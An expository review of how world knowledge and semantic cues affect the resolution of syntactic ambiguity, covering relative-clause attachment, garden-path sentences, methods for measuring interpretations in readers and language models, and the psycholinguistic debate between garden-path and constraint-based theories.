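# Semantic cues and world knowledge in sentence interpretation: people and language models compared

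## What are semantic cues, and how is an interpretation measured?

To understand a sentence, a reader must work out which words belong together and who did what to whom. Grammar often permits more than one answer, and people then choose partly by their world knowledge, which is what they have learned about which things and events are usual, possible or impossible. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have used ambiguous sentences in experiments for more than fifty years. More recently, researchers have tested language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, on the same kinds of sentences to see whether the models' interpretations match people's.

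Three English sentences show what is at stake:

- The doctor met the son of the man who had a beard.
- The doctor met the son of the woman who had a beard.
- The doctor met the daughter of the man who had a beard.

Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution*, wrote these sentences for MultiWho, a dataset of such triples in six languages. All three sentences have the same grammar, and the relative clause "who had a beard" can describe either of the two nouns in the phrase before it. In the first sentence, the son and the man are about equally likely to be the one with the beard. Few women have beards, so world knowledge favours the son in the second sentence and the man in the third. Reading the woman as the one with the beard is still grammatical, but unlikely.

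Linguists call the choice between the two nouns relative-clause attachment. In high attachment, the clause describes the head noun of the phrase ("the son"), and in low attachment, it describes the embedded noun ("the man"). High and low refer to positions in a diagram of the sentence's structure, not to word order. In Korean and Turkish, the relative clause comes first, then the embedded noun, then the head noun, so the low noun comes before the high one but is still nearest to the clause, as in English.

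The beard sentences remain ambiguous to the end, whereas other sentences are ambiguous only briefly. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most readers take "raced" as the main verb and then cannot fit "fell" into the sentence. The correct analysis is "the horse that someone raced past the barn fell". A garden-path sentence is one like this, whose opening leads readers to an analysis that later words rule out. Reanalysis is giving up the first analysis and building another. The two analyses also differ in thematic roles, the parts that participants play in an event. The horse is at first the agent of the racing (the one who acts), but after reanalysis it is the patient (the one acted on), and the agent is a rider the sentence doesn't mention.

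The plausibility of a reading is how likely the event it describes is, so an ambiguous sentence has a separate plausibility for each reading. Researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people to rate it. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) uses two sets of ratings, both on a scale from 1 to 7. For one set, people rated how common it is for, say, an actor to win an award. For the other, they rated how likely a described event was to occur in the real world.

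### Four kinds of cue

A semantic cue, in the broad sense, is any information from word meaning or world knowledge that favours one reading of a sentence over another. Such cues vary widely in strength, and results for one kind may not hold for another.

Some cues are hard restrictions. The verb "buy" requires an animate buyer, so a reader can reject "The laptop bought the teacher" by knowing only which noun is animate, without considering what teachers usually do.

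An event can be impossible even when its nouns are of the right type. In "the interpreter of the judge who was monolingual", an example from Lee and colleagues, both nouns are of the right type because any person can be monolingual. But an interpreter must know more than one language, so the clause has to describe the judge. Experiments do not always separate impossibility from animacy. Kauf and colleagues created all their impossible sentences by swapping an animate noun with an inanimate one, so a model could reject every one of them by tracking animacy alone.

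Other events are merely unusual. "The boy tutored the nanny" is odd but could be true. The beard triple also belongs here, since some women do have beards. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, built a set of Turkish relative-clause sentences around cues of this strength. One is about the bodyguard of a fashion model who ran away from reporters. Either person could have run, but the fashion model is more likely to have done so. Karakaş contrasts this with a sentence from earlier work about the nephew of a school principal who was enrolled in the school, where attaching the clause to the principal produces a nearly nonsensical reading. A reader can interpret the principal sentence by rejecting the absurd reading, but has to weigh two acceptable readings of the bodyguard sentence.

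Social stereotypes are expectations about groups of people, for instance about who enters beauty contests. They may or may not match the facts, and people can decline to act on them for reasons that have little to do with comprehension. Developers also train models not to act on them. While preparing their sentences, Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, to check "the neighbor of the boy who was a midwife". It accepted the intended cue in English but rejected it in Chinese, on the ground that midwifery is open to any gender. They suspect that training against gender bias overrode the fact that boys, unlike men, can't be midwives. Because the phrase involves both a stereotype about gender and a near-impossibility about age, an answer shows little about which of the two determined it.

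Researchers often sort their materials by the topic of the cue instead of its strength. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026), for example, uses attachment sentences with cues based on age, gender, role and logical contradiction. An age cue can range from absolute (a baby driving a car) to faint.

The terminology is not settled either. Lee and colleagues use "semantic cue" only for narrowly linguistic information, such as animacy and thematic roles, and classify plausibility and stereotypes as "world knowledge and bias". Two papers can therefore both report that a model follows semantic cues while describing quite different abilities.

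### Measuring an interpretation in people

Nobody can observe an interpretation directly. Researchers infer it from what people answer, or from where they run into trouble while reading.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice: people pick one of the offered interpretations | Which reading they end up with | When they reached it, or whether they would have noticed the ambiguity unasked |
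| Comprehension question: people answer a question about the event | Whether a mistaken reading survives to the end | Whether the mistake arose during reading or during answering |
| Self-paced reading: people press a key to reveal each word or phrase | Where reading slows down | Which reading they had in mind when it slowed |
| Eye tracking: a camera records gaze during reading | Where the eyes pause and go back | Why they do so |
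| Brain potentials: electrodes on the scalp record voltage | A response within a fraction of a second of a word | The interpretation that the person finally settles on |

Forced choice is the easiest of these methods to adapt for a model. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, participants read a sentence about the daughter of a woman who bought a dress, then saw the question "Who bought a dress?" and two possible answers on a separate screen. The experimenters balanced the order of the answers across trials. Karakaş used a speeded version and dropped 16 of 102 recruits because their average response times were more than two standard deviations from the group's. Time pressure gives participants less time to reconsider, but they still answer after reading the whole sentence.

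Reading-time experiments need a different kind of sentence, one whose grammar eventually shows which noun the relative clause describes. Eva Fernández's 2003 experiments in English and Spanish used pairs of such sentences, which Davis and van Schijndel (2020) later used to test language models in *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models Always Learn English-Like Relative Clause Attachment*. In "the nephew of the teachers that was divorced", the singular "was" forces high attachment, to "nephew". In "the nephews of the teacher that was divorced", it forces low attachment, to "teacher". If readers slow down more at or just after "was" in the high version than in the low one, they probably expected low attachment.

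Studies of sentence interpretation often report two brain responses. The N400, which peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word, is larger when the word is less predictable. The P600 comes later and follows grammatical violations and words that force reanalysis of the sentence. It also appears when a sentence is grammatical but assigns absurd roles, such as eggs eating toast, so a P600 alone doesn't show whether the problem is grammar or meaning.

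### What a language model computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens before. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that appear in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence.

That output does not show the sentence's structure, including which noun a clause describes. The model assigns "The doctor met the son of the man who had a beard" one probability, whether the son or the man has the beard. To measure a preference, a researcher has to find or construct a place where the two readings lead to different words, or ask the model directly. When researchers write that a model "prefers" a reading, they usually mean that it gives more probability to words that fit that reading.

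The basic unit of measurement is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. (Natural logarithms give nats.) Psycholinguists often use surprisal because people tend to take longer to read words with higher surprisal, so they can use it to relate a model's predictions to reading times.

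**Surprisal at a disambiguating word.** Davis and van Schijndel measured surprisal at the verb that settles the attachment and subtracted:

preference = surprisal(verb, high version) − surprisal(verb, low version)

A positive result means that the model favours low attachment. For example, suppose a model gives "was" a probability of 0.02 after "the nephews of the teacher that", where the verb forces low attachment, and 0.005 after "the nephew of the teachers that", where it forces high attachment. The surprisals are about 5.64 and 7.64 bits, so the preference score is 2 bits. This means the verb is four times (2²) as probable when low attachment is correct.

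This method measures the same word in both versions, so the overall frequency of "was" cannot explain the difference. However, it depends on number agreement. English "had" is the same for singular and plural, so the method cannot be applied to the beard triple by changing the number of the nouns, and Chinese and Japanese verbs do not mark number.

**Comparison of whole sentences.** The researcher adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each of two sentences and checks which total is higher. Kauf and colleagues compared "The nanny tutored the boy" with "The boy tutored the nanny", for example. The totals also depend on how common the individual words are, how long the sentence is and how the model splits it into tokens. In addition, people tend to write about what is new or unusual and leave out the obvious, so frequency in text is an imperfect guide to frequency in the world.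 Using a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one controlled respect, removes many of these influences but not all of them.

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with sentences about the moon. People on Earth have more occasion to mention "the moon" than "a moon", and very little to mention several moons. The probability a model assigns to a sentence therefore depends on both how well-formed the sentence is and how likely anyone is to want to express its message. The likelihood of the message is noise in a study of grammar, but it is close to what researchers want to measure in a study of plausibility. Even then, it is combined with everything else that affects the probability.

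**Mean log-probability of two continuations.** A sentence that stays ambiguous can be given two endings, each compatible with only one reading. Karakaş scored each ending y, of k tokens, after the ambiguous sentence x:

s(y | x) = (1/k) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Δ = s(high ending | x) − s(low ending | x)

A positive Δ means high attachment, which is the opposite of the sign convention in Davis and van Schijndel.

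Dividing by k keeps a longer ending from scoring lower merely because it has more tokens, but it can also change which ending scores higher. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a two-token ending has a total log-probability of −6 and a three-token ending has −7.5. The shorter ending has the higher total, but the longer one has the higher mean, at −2.5 against −3.

The choice of score can change a model's measured accuracy. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, tested 19 open models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on Ukrainian grammar. Some pairs tested the vocative, the special form of a name that Ukrainian requires for addressing someone, which is on average about half a token longer than the ordinary form. The models favoured the correct vocative in 15.3 per cent of pairs when scored by total log-probability,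 and in 32.3 per cent when scored per token. For agreement between subject and verb, per-token scoring instead lowered accuracy from 95.1 to 88.6 per cent. Some studies use SLOR, a score that corrects for word frequency as well as length.

In a **prompted choice**, the researcher shows the model the sentence, a question and numbered answers, and asks for a number. This method is the closest to the human forced choice, so it is the most tempting to compare with it directly. It does not require access to the model's probabilities, but if they are available, the researcher can compare the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2".

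### Why a prompted answer and a probability can disagree

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, use the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" to illustrate the problem. A researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word, or quote the fragment inside a question and ask which word is most likely to come next. These are predictions in two different contexts, and a language model's design doesn't force them to match. The question also requires the model to treat the fragment as something to be judged, interpret the instruction and produce an answer in the right format. A failure at any of these steps looks the same as a failure to learn subject-verb agreement.

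Hu and Levy tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 series (2022) and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. Direct probabilities nearly always gave better scores than prompting, and the two methods agreed less as the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the linguistic knowledge being tested.

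The wording of the prompt also matters a great deal. Kauf and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B (2023), which had further training to follow requests, on sentence pairs like the one about the nanny and the boy. It gave the plausible sentence the higher log-probability in 73 per cent of pairs. When asked which sentence was more plausible, it chose correctly in 84 per cent. When asked for a yes or no on the plausibility of each sentence separately, it got both right in only 46 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

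Answer position is another source of disagreement. Ten of the 19 models that Babarytskyi and colleagues tested gave the same letter for more than 95 per cent of pairs, whichever sentence the letter stood for. Larger models can also be affected. When Lee and colleagues listed the answers in the order of the sentence, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) chose high attachment for 37.5 per cent of ambiguous Japanese sentences, compared with 9.4 per cent when the answers were reversed. Lee and colleagues describe the models' answers as generally consistent across orders, which seems generous given a gap of that size.

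The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the probability advantage of the correct answer. Gemma 3 12B, a 2025 base model from Google without instruction tuning, chose the same sentence in both orders for only 19 per cent of the Ukrainian pairs, yet it was 84.6 per cent correct after averaging. Babarytskyi and colleagues attribute the high score to position bias, but a pure position bias would cancel out in the average and leave accuracy near 50 per cent. A likelier explanation is that the sentences shifted the answer probabilities in the right direction, but not by enough to change which letter was most probable. Such shifts can't be measured in a closed model that returns only its chosen letter.

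Poor task-following cannot fully explain why prompted answers and probabilities disagree, because they disagree even in models that do well on both. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models from 2024 on English grammar. Accuracy was high by either method, but agreement between the methods was only about 0.25 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's prompted answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a near-identical model. A model's answers to questions about sentences therefore do not seem to be a readout of the probabilities it would use to produce those sentences.

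Probability is not always the better measure. Song and colleagues found that models with 70 billion parameters or more did better when prompted, and newer models show the same reversal more sharply. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families (2025 and 2026) on emphasis. A reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?" can naturally stress "senator", the recipient, but stressing "book" is odd. Small models did better by probability, while the largest Gemma 4 model did far better by forced choice, reaching 95.3 per cent with one prompt.

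Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely produce capitals or bold type unasked, so both replies are improbable as output and comparing their probabilities gives noisy results. In a forced choice, the unusual typography is already in the input. To test this explanation, Pasternak replaced the capitals and bold type with random strings of symbols, which are even more unusual. Accuracy measured by probability fell more than accuracy measured by forced choice, as the explanation predicts. Implausible events may raise the same problem, because models rarely write about them either. Pasternak lists nonsensical and false sentences among the cases to test next.

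Researchers often can't choose how to measure a model's interpretation. For example, OpenAI stopped letting users obtain the probability of arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. When a model is available only through a restricted interface like this, researchers can usually only prompt it to choose an answer. Most of the probability results come from open models, many of them small. Reported differences between two models can therefore be partly due to how each was measured.

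## Does plausibility guide readers' first analysis of a sentence?

World knowledge affects which reading people settle on, but psycholinguists have disagreed since the early 1980s about when it does so. Readers analyse a sentence word by word, so at an ambiguous word they often have to favour one structure before the evidence is complete. Plausibility may help them make that early choice, or they may choose on grammatical grounds alone and use plausibility only afterwards, to check and repair the result.

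Much of the evidence comes from sentences with the same ambiguity as "The horse raced past the barn fell". In "The defendant examined", "examined" can be the main verb, or it can begin a reduced relative clause, as in "The defendant examined by the lawyer turned out to be unreliable". The clause is called reduced because it omits "who was". Adding those words removes the ambiguity, so experimenters can use the full version as a control. If readers spend longer on "by the lawyer" in the reduced version than in the full one, the difference is how much the garden path slowed them.

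### Two theories of the first choice

The linguist Lyn Frazier and her colleagues developed garden-path theory, which holds that readers first build a single structure without consulting meaning. Two principles determine which structure they build. *Eye movements in reading and information processing* (Clifton, Ferreira and colleagues, 2016) illustrates both with sentences from Frazier and Keith Rayner's 1982 eye-tracking study.

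Under Minimal Attachment, readers choose the structure with the fewest nodes, the branching points in a diagram of the sentence. In "The second wife will claim the inheritance belongs to her", readers at first take "the inheritance" as the object of "claim", because the correct analysis requires a new clause. Under Late Closure, readers add each new word to the phrase they are already building, if the grammar allows it. In "Since Jay always jogs a mile seems like a very short distance", they attach "a mile" to "jogs", which leaves "seems" without a subject. In "the son of the man who had a beard", Late Closure favours low attachment (the man has the beard), because readers are still building the phrase "the man" when they reach the relative clause.

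Frazier and Rayner found disrupted eye movements at "belongs" and "seems", as the principles predict. On their account, readers take the simplest structure because it is ready first, without comparing it to others. Ferreira and Henderson (1990), summarizing Minimal Attachment, say that readers compute a more complex structure if the first turns out to be wrong. For "The defendant examined", the simplest structure is a main clause with the defendant as the agent.

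Constraint-based theories reject a separate first stage. Maryellen MacDonald, Neal Pearlmutter and Mark Seidenberg set out one version in 1994, and John Trueswell and Michael Tanenhaus developed another. *The Role of Lexical Frequency in Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* (Trueswell, 1996) describes the shared idea that when readers reach a verb like "searched", its past-tense and participle forms both become available, and grammatical and semantic cues compete at once to decide between them. These cues include plausibility and how often the verb occurs as a participle.

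The two theories make different predictions about "the evidence examined by the lawyer". Evidence can't examine anything, so if readers use that fact from the start, they should avoid the garden path, or at least have less trouble with it. They should go wrong just as often as they do with "the defendant" if they choose structure first.

### The evidence and the defendant

Rayner, Marcia Carlson and Frazier ran an early test in 1983 using "The florist sent the flowers was very pleased" and a matching sentence about a performer. Performers are more likely than florists to receive flowers, so world knowledge favours the correct reading of the performer sentence. Readers paraphrased that sentence more accurately, but "was very pleased" disrupted their eye movements equally in both sentences. The test was fairly weak because, as McRae, Spivey-Knowlton and Tanenhaus (1998) point out in *Modeling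 the Influence of Thematic Fit (and Other Constraints)*, florists must receive flowers too, and the cue depends on "the flowers", which comes after the ambiguous verb.

Ferreira and Clifton (1986), in *The independence of syntactic processing*, used a stronger cue and moved it to the start of the sentence. They tracked readers' eyes on reduced relative clauses, such as "the evidence examined by the lawyer", and on full ones, with either a person or an inanimate thing as the subject. Readers took longer at "by the lawyer" in the reduced version than in the full one, and the difference was about as large for inanimate subjects as for people. Readers also spent longer on "examined" when the subject was inanimate, so Ferreira and Clifton concluded that they noticed the bad fit but could not use it to choose the right structure.

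In *Semantic influences on parsing*, Trueswell, Tanenhaus and Garnsey (1994) repeated the design in two eye-tracking experiments, using nouns that favoured the relative-clause reading more strongly. This time only animate subjects produced clear difficulty. When they compared individual items, inanimate nouns that were very good patients for their verbs caused no measurable difficulty, while poorer ones produced a pattern like the one Ferreira and Clifton found in 1986. On this view, Ferreira and Clifton had found no benefit because too many of their items gave only a weak cue.

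Constraint-based researchers gave two other reasons for the 1986 result. The first was the choice of verbs, many of which occur mostly in the past tense and therefore favour a main clause. In a later experiment, Trueswell found that an inanimate subject removed the difficulty only for verbs that are common as participles. The second was how much text readers could see at once. People reading normally often pick up a short word like "by" while still looking at the verb before it. Burgess, Tanenhaus and Hoffman (1994), in *Parafoveal and Semantic Effects on Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution*, showed readers either one or two words at a time. Inanimate subjects eliminated the difficulty when "examined by" appeared as a unit, but animacy had a weaker and later effect when the words appeared singly.

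Clifton, Traxler and colleagues (2003) then returned to the 1994 materials in *The use of thematic role information in parsing*. Their first experiment varied the animacy of the subject, the presence of the ambiguity, and whether readers could see the disambiguating words in advance. The ambiguous sentences disrupted reading regardless of animacy or preview. Sentences with inanimate subjects, such as "evidence", were easier overall, but this was also true in the full, unambiguous version, so animacy did not seem to help with the ambiguity in particular.

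The same materials can give opposite answers, depending largely on the eye-movement measure. First-pass time adds up the fixations on a region from when the eyes enter it until they leave in either direction. Regression-path duration continues until the eyes move past the region to the right, so it includes any rereading of earlier words. Suppose a confused reader looks at "by the lawyer" for 250 milliseconds, jumps back to "the evidence" for 400, returns for 200 and moves on. First-pass time is 250 milliseconds and regression-path duration is 850. Another reader who spends 300 milliseconds on the phrase and continues has a time of 300 milliseconds on both measures, and so looks slower than the confused reader in first-pass time. The 1994 benefit of inanimate subjects appeared mainly in first-pass time, while the 2003 garden paths were clearest in regression-path duration.

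Regression-path duration is the more convincing measure of whether readers had trouble, since quickly looking back from a phrase suggests difficulty. But it is less precise about timing, because it combines the time spent first reading the phrase with the time spent revising the interpretation.

Zhang and Witzel (2021), in *The interaction of semantic information and parsing biases*, tried to avoid the problem with a task that allows no rereading. In the maze task, participants see each word next to a distractor and choose the one that continues the sentence. They gave 32 people sentences about the defendant and the evidence. People took 1,411 milliseconds to choose "examined" directly after "the evidence" and 1,141 after "the evidence that was", so they had registered the misfit before reaching "by". At "by", they were still 89 milliseconds slower without "that was" than with it. For "the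 defendant", the difference was 237 milliseconds.

Zhang and Witzel conclude that meaning cannot override the structural preference and only makes reanalysis easier. The remaining 89-millisecond slowdown counts against the claim that a good semantic cue eliminates the garden path. But a constraint-based theorist would also expect a smaller slowdown after "the evidence", and the data can't show whether it is smaller because repair was easier or because the wrong analysis was weaker from the start. The task also presents words one at a time, the condition in which Burgess and colleagues had found animacy least effective.

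### From impossible events to unusual ones

Evidence cannot examine anything because it is inanimate. Many languages mark animacy in their grammar, so a theory could let animacy affect the first analysis while still excluding world knowledge. Impossible events also seem to disrupt reading sooner than unusual ones. In *The Effect of Plausibility* (Rayner, Warren and colleagues, 2004), people read about someone using a knife to chop carrots, an axe to chop them, or a pump to inflate them. Inflating carrots with a pump disrupted reading as soon as people reached "carrots", while chopping them with an axe affected only later measures that included rereading.

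McRae and colleagues therefore kept animacy constant and compared "The cop arrested by the detective" with "The crook arrested by the detective". Both subjects are people, but they differ in thematic fit, which is how well a noun suits a role in the particular event a verb describes. To measure it, the researchers asked 36 people to rate from 1 to 7 how common it is for a cop, a crook and others to arrest someone and to be arrested. The cop averaged 6.7 for arresting and 1.6 for being arrested, while the crook averaged 1.2 and 5.9. The researchers chose 40 verbs with pairs of nouns whose ratings were similarly lopsided.

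They then built a competition model, a small program in which the main-clause and relative-clause readings compete for support. At the verb, three cues supply it:

- thematic fit, from the ratings
- a general bias towards main clauses, set at 0.92 against 0.08 because 92 per cent of sentences with such openings in a corpus turned out to be main clauses
- the verb's form, or how often its "-ed" form is a participle and how often a past tense

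Each cycle of the model has three steps. In the equations, S(c,a) is the support that cue c gives to reading a, w(c) is the cue's weight, and I(a) is the reading's activation.

Normalise: S′(c,a) = S(c,a) / Σₐ S(c,a)

Combine: I(a) = Σ_c w(c) × S′(c,a)

Feed back: new S(c,a) = S′(c,a) + I(a) × w(c) × S′(c,a)

Take "The crook arrested", with the average ratings for nouns of this type. On the model's scale, which starts at 0, thematic fit gives 5 to the relative clause and 1 to the main clause. Normalising turns these into 0.833 and 0.167. With the published weights, rounded, the first cycle looks like this:

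| Cue | Weight | Relative clause, normalised | Main clause, normalised | Relative clause, after feedback | Main clause, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main-clause bias | 0.51 | 0.080 | 0.920 | 0.098 | 1.188 |
| Thematic fit | 0.37 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.966 | 0.202 |
| Verb form | 0.12 | 0.670 | 0.330 | 0.705 | 0.353 |

The relative clause gets 0.51 × 0.080 + 0.37 × 0.833 + 0.12 × 0.670, or about 0.430, and the main clause gets the remaining 0.570. Feedback then increases each cue's support for a reading in proportion to that reading's current score, so the leading reading gains more. At the next cycle, the relative clause falls to 0.425. Over many cycles, these small changes turn a slight lead into a clear preference. For "The cop arrested", thematic fit also favours the main clause, and the relative clause starts at only about 0.20.

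A modeller could cheat by adjusting the weights until the model matches the reading times. McRae and colleagues instead set them from a separate task, in which 120 students completed sentence fragments without time pressure. The students treated "The crook arrested" as the start of a relative clause 22.4 per cent of the time, and "The cop arrested" 1.0 per cent of the time. The researchers searched for weights that reproduced those percentages, then kept those weights fixed when predicting reading times.

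The model predicts that a helpful semantic cue will make "arrested by" harder to read and the later words easier. In the reading experiment, people saw two words at a time, so "by" appeared together with "arrested". "By" favours the relative clause by 0.8 to 0.2, and the researchers gave it a quarter of the total weight. That raises the relative clause to about 0.52 for the crook, almost a tie, and 0.35 for the cop. Competition ends when one reading reaches a threshold that falls slightly on every cycle, so near ties last longest, and longer competition represents slower reading.

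That is what happened. The table gives the extra reading time for the reduced version, in milliseconds:

| Words on screen | The cop … | The crook … |
|---|---|---|
| arrested by | 24 | 61 |
| the detective | 44 | 32 |
| was guilty | 49 | −1 |

(The paper is slightly untidy here. A summary paragraph gives 42 and 44 for the last two cop figures, and the text mentions forty readers where the statistics imply 48.)

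McRae and colleagues also built a garden-path version of their model, in which only the main-clause bias operates at "arrested by" and the other cues join one region later. It predicted no extra reading time there for the crook, and its average error was 19.35 cycles of competition, against 4.60 for the model that used every cue at once. This version is uncharitable to garden-path theorists, who didn't have to assume that meaning is delayed by a whole region, because Ferreira and Clifton had already found that readers notice a bad agent at the verb itself. When McRae and colleagues shortened the delay to four cycles, which they equate to roughly 10 to 25 milliseconds, the error fell to 5.34.

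When the weights were free to vary, the two models fit the reading times about equally well, with best errors of 2.61 and 2.77, but they still differed on the completion task. The short-delay model, with its new weights, treated "The crook arrested" as the start of a relative clause at least 55 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for people. Counting this against the short-delay model assumes that people weigh cues the same way when they read quickly and when they complete sentences at leisure. McRae and colleagues acknowledge that with free weights either theory can fit almost any pattern of reading times. Their experiment shows that ordinary event knowledge affects reading very early, but it does not rule out a brief structural stage before that.

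### Verbs, fillers and babies with champagne

If cues compete, a weak cue should matter most when the others are evenly balanced. Susan Garnsey and colleagues found this in 1997 with sentences like "The student forgot the solution was in the back of the book", where "the solution" looks at first like the object of "forgot". Some verbs usually take an object and others, such as "hoped", usually take a clause. *Cloze, Frequency, Surprisal, or Plausibility* (Ceháková and Chromý, 2026) reports that in the 1997 study, the noun's plausibility as an object affected reading when the verb favoured neither continuation strongly, but made no significant difference when the verb had a strong preference.

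This is hard to reconcile with the simple form of Minimal Attachment, which favours the object analysis whatever the verb. It also leaves plausibility a smaller role, since readers seem to need it mainly when the verb does not clearly favour one analysis.

Experiments in Danish also found that verbs matter, but found evidence against an early role for plausibility. *Structure before Meaning* (Kizach, Nyvad and Christensen, 2013) used questions equivalent to "Which plan has the board refused to make?" and "Which floor has the board refused to lay?" (Danish uses the same verb for making a plan and laying a floor.) At "refused", a reader may tentatively take the opening phrase as its object. A board can refuse a plan but would not normally refuse a floor. The next word, "to", shows that the phrase belongs with a later verb.

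Sixty people read such questions in a maze task. They were slower at "refused" in the floor version, but Kizach and colleagues rightly treat that result as ambiguous, since readers could have been either checking a structure they had already built or dealing with conflicting cues. The researchers therefore compared the two versions at "to". If implausibility stops readers from attaching "which floor" to "refused", only the plan version requires reanalysis at "to", so people should read that word more slowly in the plan version. Kizach and colleagues found no significant difference (p = 0.38) and concluded that readers attach first and evaluate afterwards.

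This is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the experiment had only eight pairs of sentences and a null result does not show that two conditions are equal. Readers were slightly slower at "to" in the plan version, as the opposing account predicts, but the standard error was larger than the difference. The experiment on verbs is more persuasive. In sentences meaning "The philosopher heard the lecture on ethics evoked enthusiasm", 32 readers slowed down at "evoked" much more after "heard" than after "thought", which cannot take "the lecture" as its object (p = 0.0006). So readers do use what they know about individual verbs, even if plausibility does not guide their first analysis.

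Japanese allows a different test, because a relative clause comes before its noun and nothing marks its beginning. Arai and Nakamura (2016), in *It's Harder to Break a Relationship When you Commit Long*, used sentences meaning "The baby stared at the actress who spilled the milk". The Japanese words arrive in the order baby, milk, spilled, actress, stared at, so until readers reach "actress", the baby appears to have spilled the milk. In half the sentences, champagne replaced the milk, because a baby is less likely to spill champagne. They also placed extra phrases ("on the table", "wildly") either before or after the object. The words were the same in both versions, but readers had the object in mind for longer when it came before these phrases.

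They tracked the eyes of 40 readers. When the object was "milk", people spent 342 milliseconds on "actress" before moving on if the extra phrases came after the object, and 316 if they came before it. When the object was "champagne", the times were 304 and 319, and the difference was not reliable. A plausible object seems to strengthen readers' commitment to the wrong analysis as more compatible words arrive, which researchers call digging in.

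Arai and Nakamura see this as clear evidence against garden-path theory. It does show that plausibility affects reading before the sentence's structure is clear. But several words separate the object from "actress", so readers have time to attach the champagne by structure alone and then begin to doubt that attachment. The effect is also small, and it appeared in first-pass times only after the researchers removed trials in which people looked back.

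Their argument against surprisal also has a gap. They reason that word order did not change how predictable the relative clause was, because people completing the fragments almost never produced one in either order. For the milk sentences, each order yielded one relative clause among 1,248 completions. Counts that low cannot distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, a difference of more than three bits of surprisal.

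### What predicts difficulty across many sentence types?

Each of these experiments tested one or two structures, usually with materials that made the contrast in plausibility as sharp as possible. Ceháková and Chromý compared 11 types of garden path to find which property of a sentence best predicts how much trouble readers have. They used 66 Czech sentences, with unambiguous controls, and analysed data from 295 readers. Participants did a self-paced reading task and answered a question about the wrong interpretation after each sentence.

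In one sentence, the noun for a female shopkeeper has a form that could be either accusative or dative. Readers first understand that Luděk searched the shopkeeper, then find out that he searched the shopkeeper's van. The researchers compared four kinds of predictor:

- **Cloze.** Another 115 people completed the sentence from just before the disambiguating word. The score was the share of completions that fitted the wrong reading, or the right one.
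- **Frequency.** A corpus showed how often the verb occurs in each structure.
- **Surprisal.** This came from CzeGPT-2, a Czech language model from 2024 with 124 million parameters.
- **Plausibility.** A group of 111 people rated the events on a 100-point scale.

Cloze was clearly the best predictor. The more completions fitted the wrong reading, the longer people took at the disambiguating word and the word after it, and the more questions they got wrong. High surprisal at the disambiguating word predicted slower reading only at the following word. Frequency did not reliably predict the size of the garden-path effect, and neither did the plausibility of the wrong reading, in either reading times or answers. Huang and colleagues also found no significant effect of this plausibility on reading times in a 2024 English study of 2,000 readers. People did answer more accurately when the correct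 reading was plausible, so meaning seems to have helped them recover from the wrong one.

Cloze responses show which reading people adopt after weighing everything in the fragment, including plausibility, so this result doesn't show that structure outweighs meaning. In McRae and colleagues' completion task, replacing "the cop" with "the crook" raised the share of relative clauses from 1 to 22 per cent. The Czech result fits the constraint-based idea that a combination of cues matters more than any one of them. It is weaker evidence about timing, because people completing a sentence can think for as long as they like.

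Ceháková and Chromý also left out clearly implausible wrong readings, such as evidence examining something, because they wanted every sentence to mislead. The average wrong reading scored 70 out of 100 for plausibility. Their sentences therefore test whether a very likely event misleads people more than a fairly likely one.

The effects in the older experiments may be real for sharp contrasts and for particular verbs and structures, but they do not support a general rule that garden paths get worse as the wrong reading gets more plausible. Some of the key results are also statistically fragile. The interaction between thematic fit and ambiguity at "arrested by" had p-values just below 0.03 and 0.04, and those for the Japanese interactions were just below 0.05. Ceháková and Chromý, who had to correct for 24 tests of reading time, treated no result with a p-value above 0.002 as significant.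 The earlier studies ran fewer tests and didn't need so strict a limit, but larger replications with the original sharp contrasts would be more useful than further argument about the old data.

### What survives on each side

The central observation of garden-path theory still holds. Readers commit to an analysis early, strongly favour the main clause, and often have trouble despite a good semantic cue. Katherine Binder, Susan Duffy and Rayner added further evidence in 2001. They reasoned that if cues simply compete, the right ones should make the simple structure harder than the complex one. For example, "The patient cured the inexperienced doctor" should mislead readers into expecting a patient whom someone cured. They found no such reversed garden path in three experiments, some with a context that encouraged the mistake. The competition model weakens this evidence, though. With McRae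 and colleagues' weights, the main clause stays ahead at the verb even when the subject is something that typically undergoes the action, so a constraint-based theory need not predict a reversal for the sentence alone.

Garden-path theory's claim that structure alone determines the first analysis is no longer tenable, because readers use their knowledge of particular verbs at a point where Minimal Attachment predicts that they ignore it. If there is still a stage at which plausibility has no influence, it probably lasts only a few tens of milliseconds, too short for the usual reading experiments to isolate.

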